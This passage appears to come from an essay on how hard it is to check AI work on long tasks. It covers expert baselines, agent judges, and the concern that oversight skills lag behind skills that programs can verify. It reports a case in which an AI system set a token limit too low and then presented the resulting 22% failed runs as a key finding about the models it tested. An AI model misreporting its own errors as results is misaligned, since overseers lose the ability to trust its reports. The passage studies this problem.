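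A correct calculation can also be misinterpreted. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A program could have confirmed the 22% figure, but somebody had to recognise that the low limit had caused it.

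For long tasks, even finding out what a competent person would produce is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two experts complete each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That cost covers measuring a model's ability rather than checking each piece of its work, but a new model may need harder tasks and new reference solutions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

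Splitting a long task into parts makes some of it checkable. A program can look up every package, test every function and compare every reported command with the log. But it can't check whether the parts together do what the user wanted, and the Qwen team's agent judges were unreliable on that question.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily verify answers and developers can use the results as training rewards. If these rewards explain the faster progress, models will improve fastest at work that tools can already check, while the judgement needed to oversee the rest improves more slowly.
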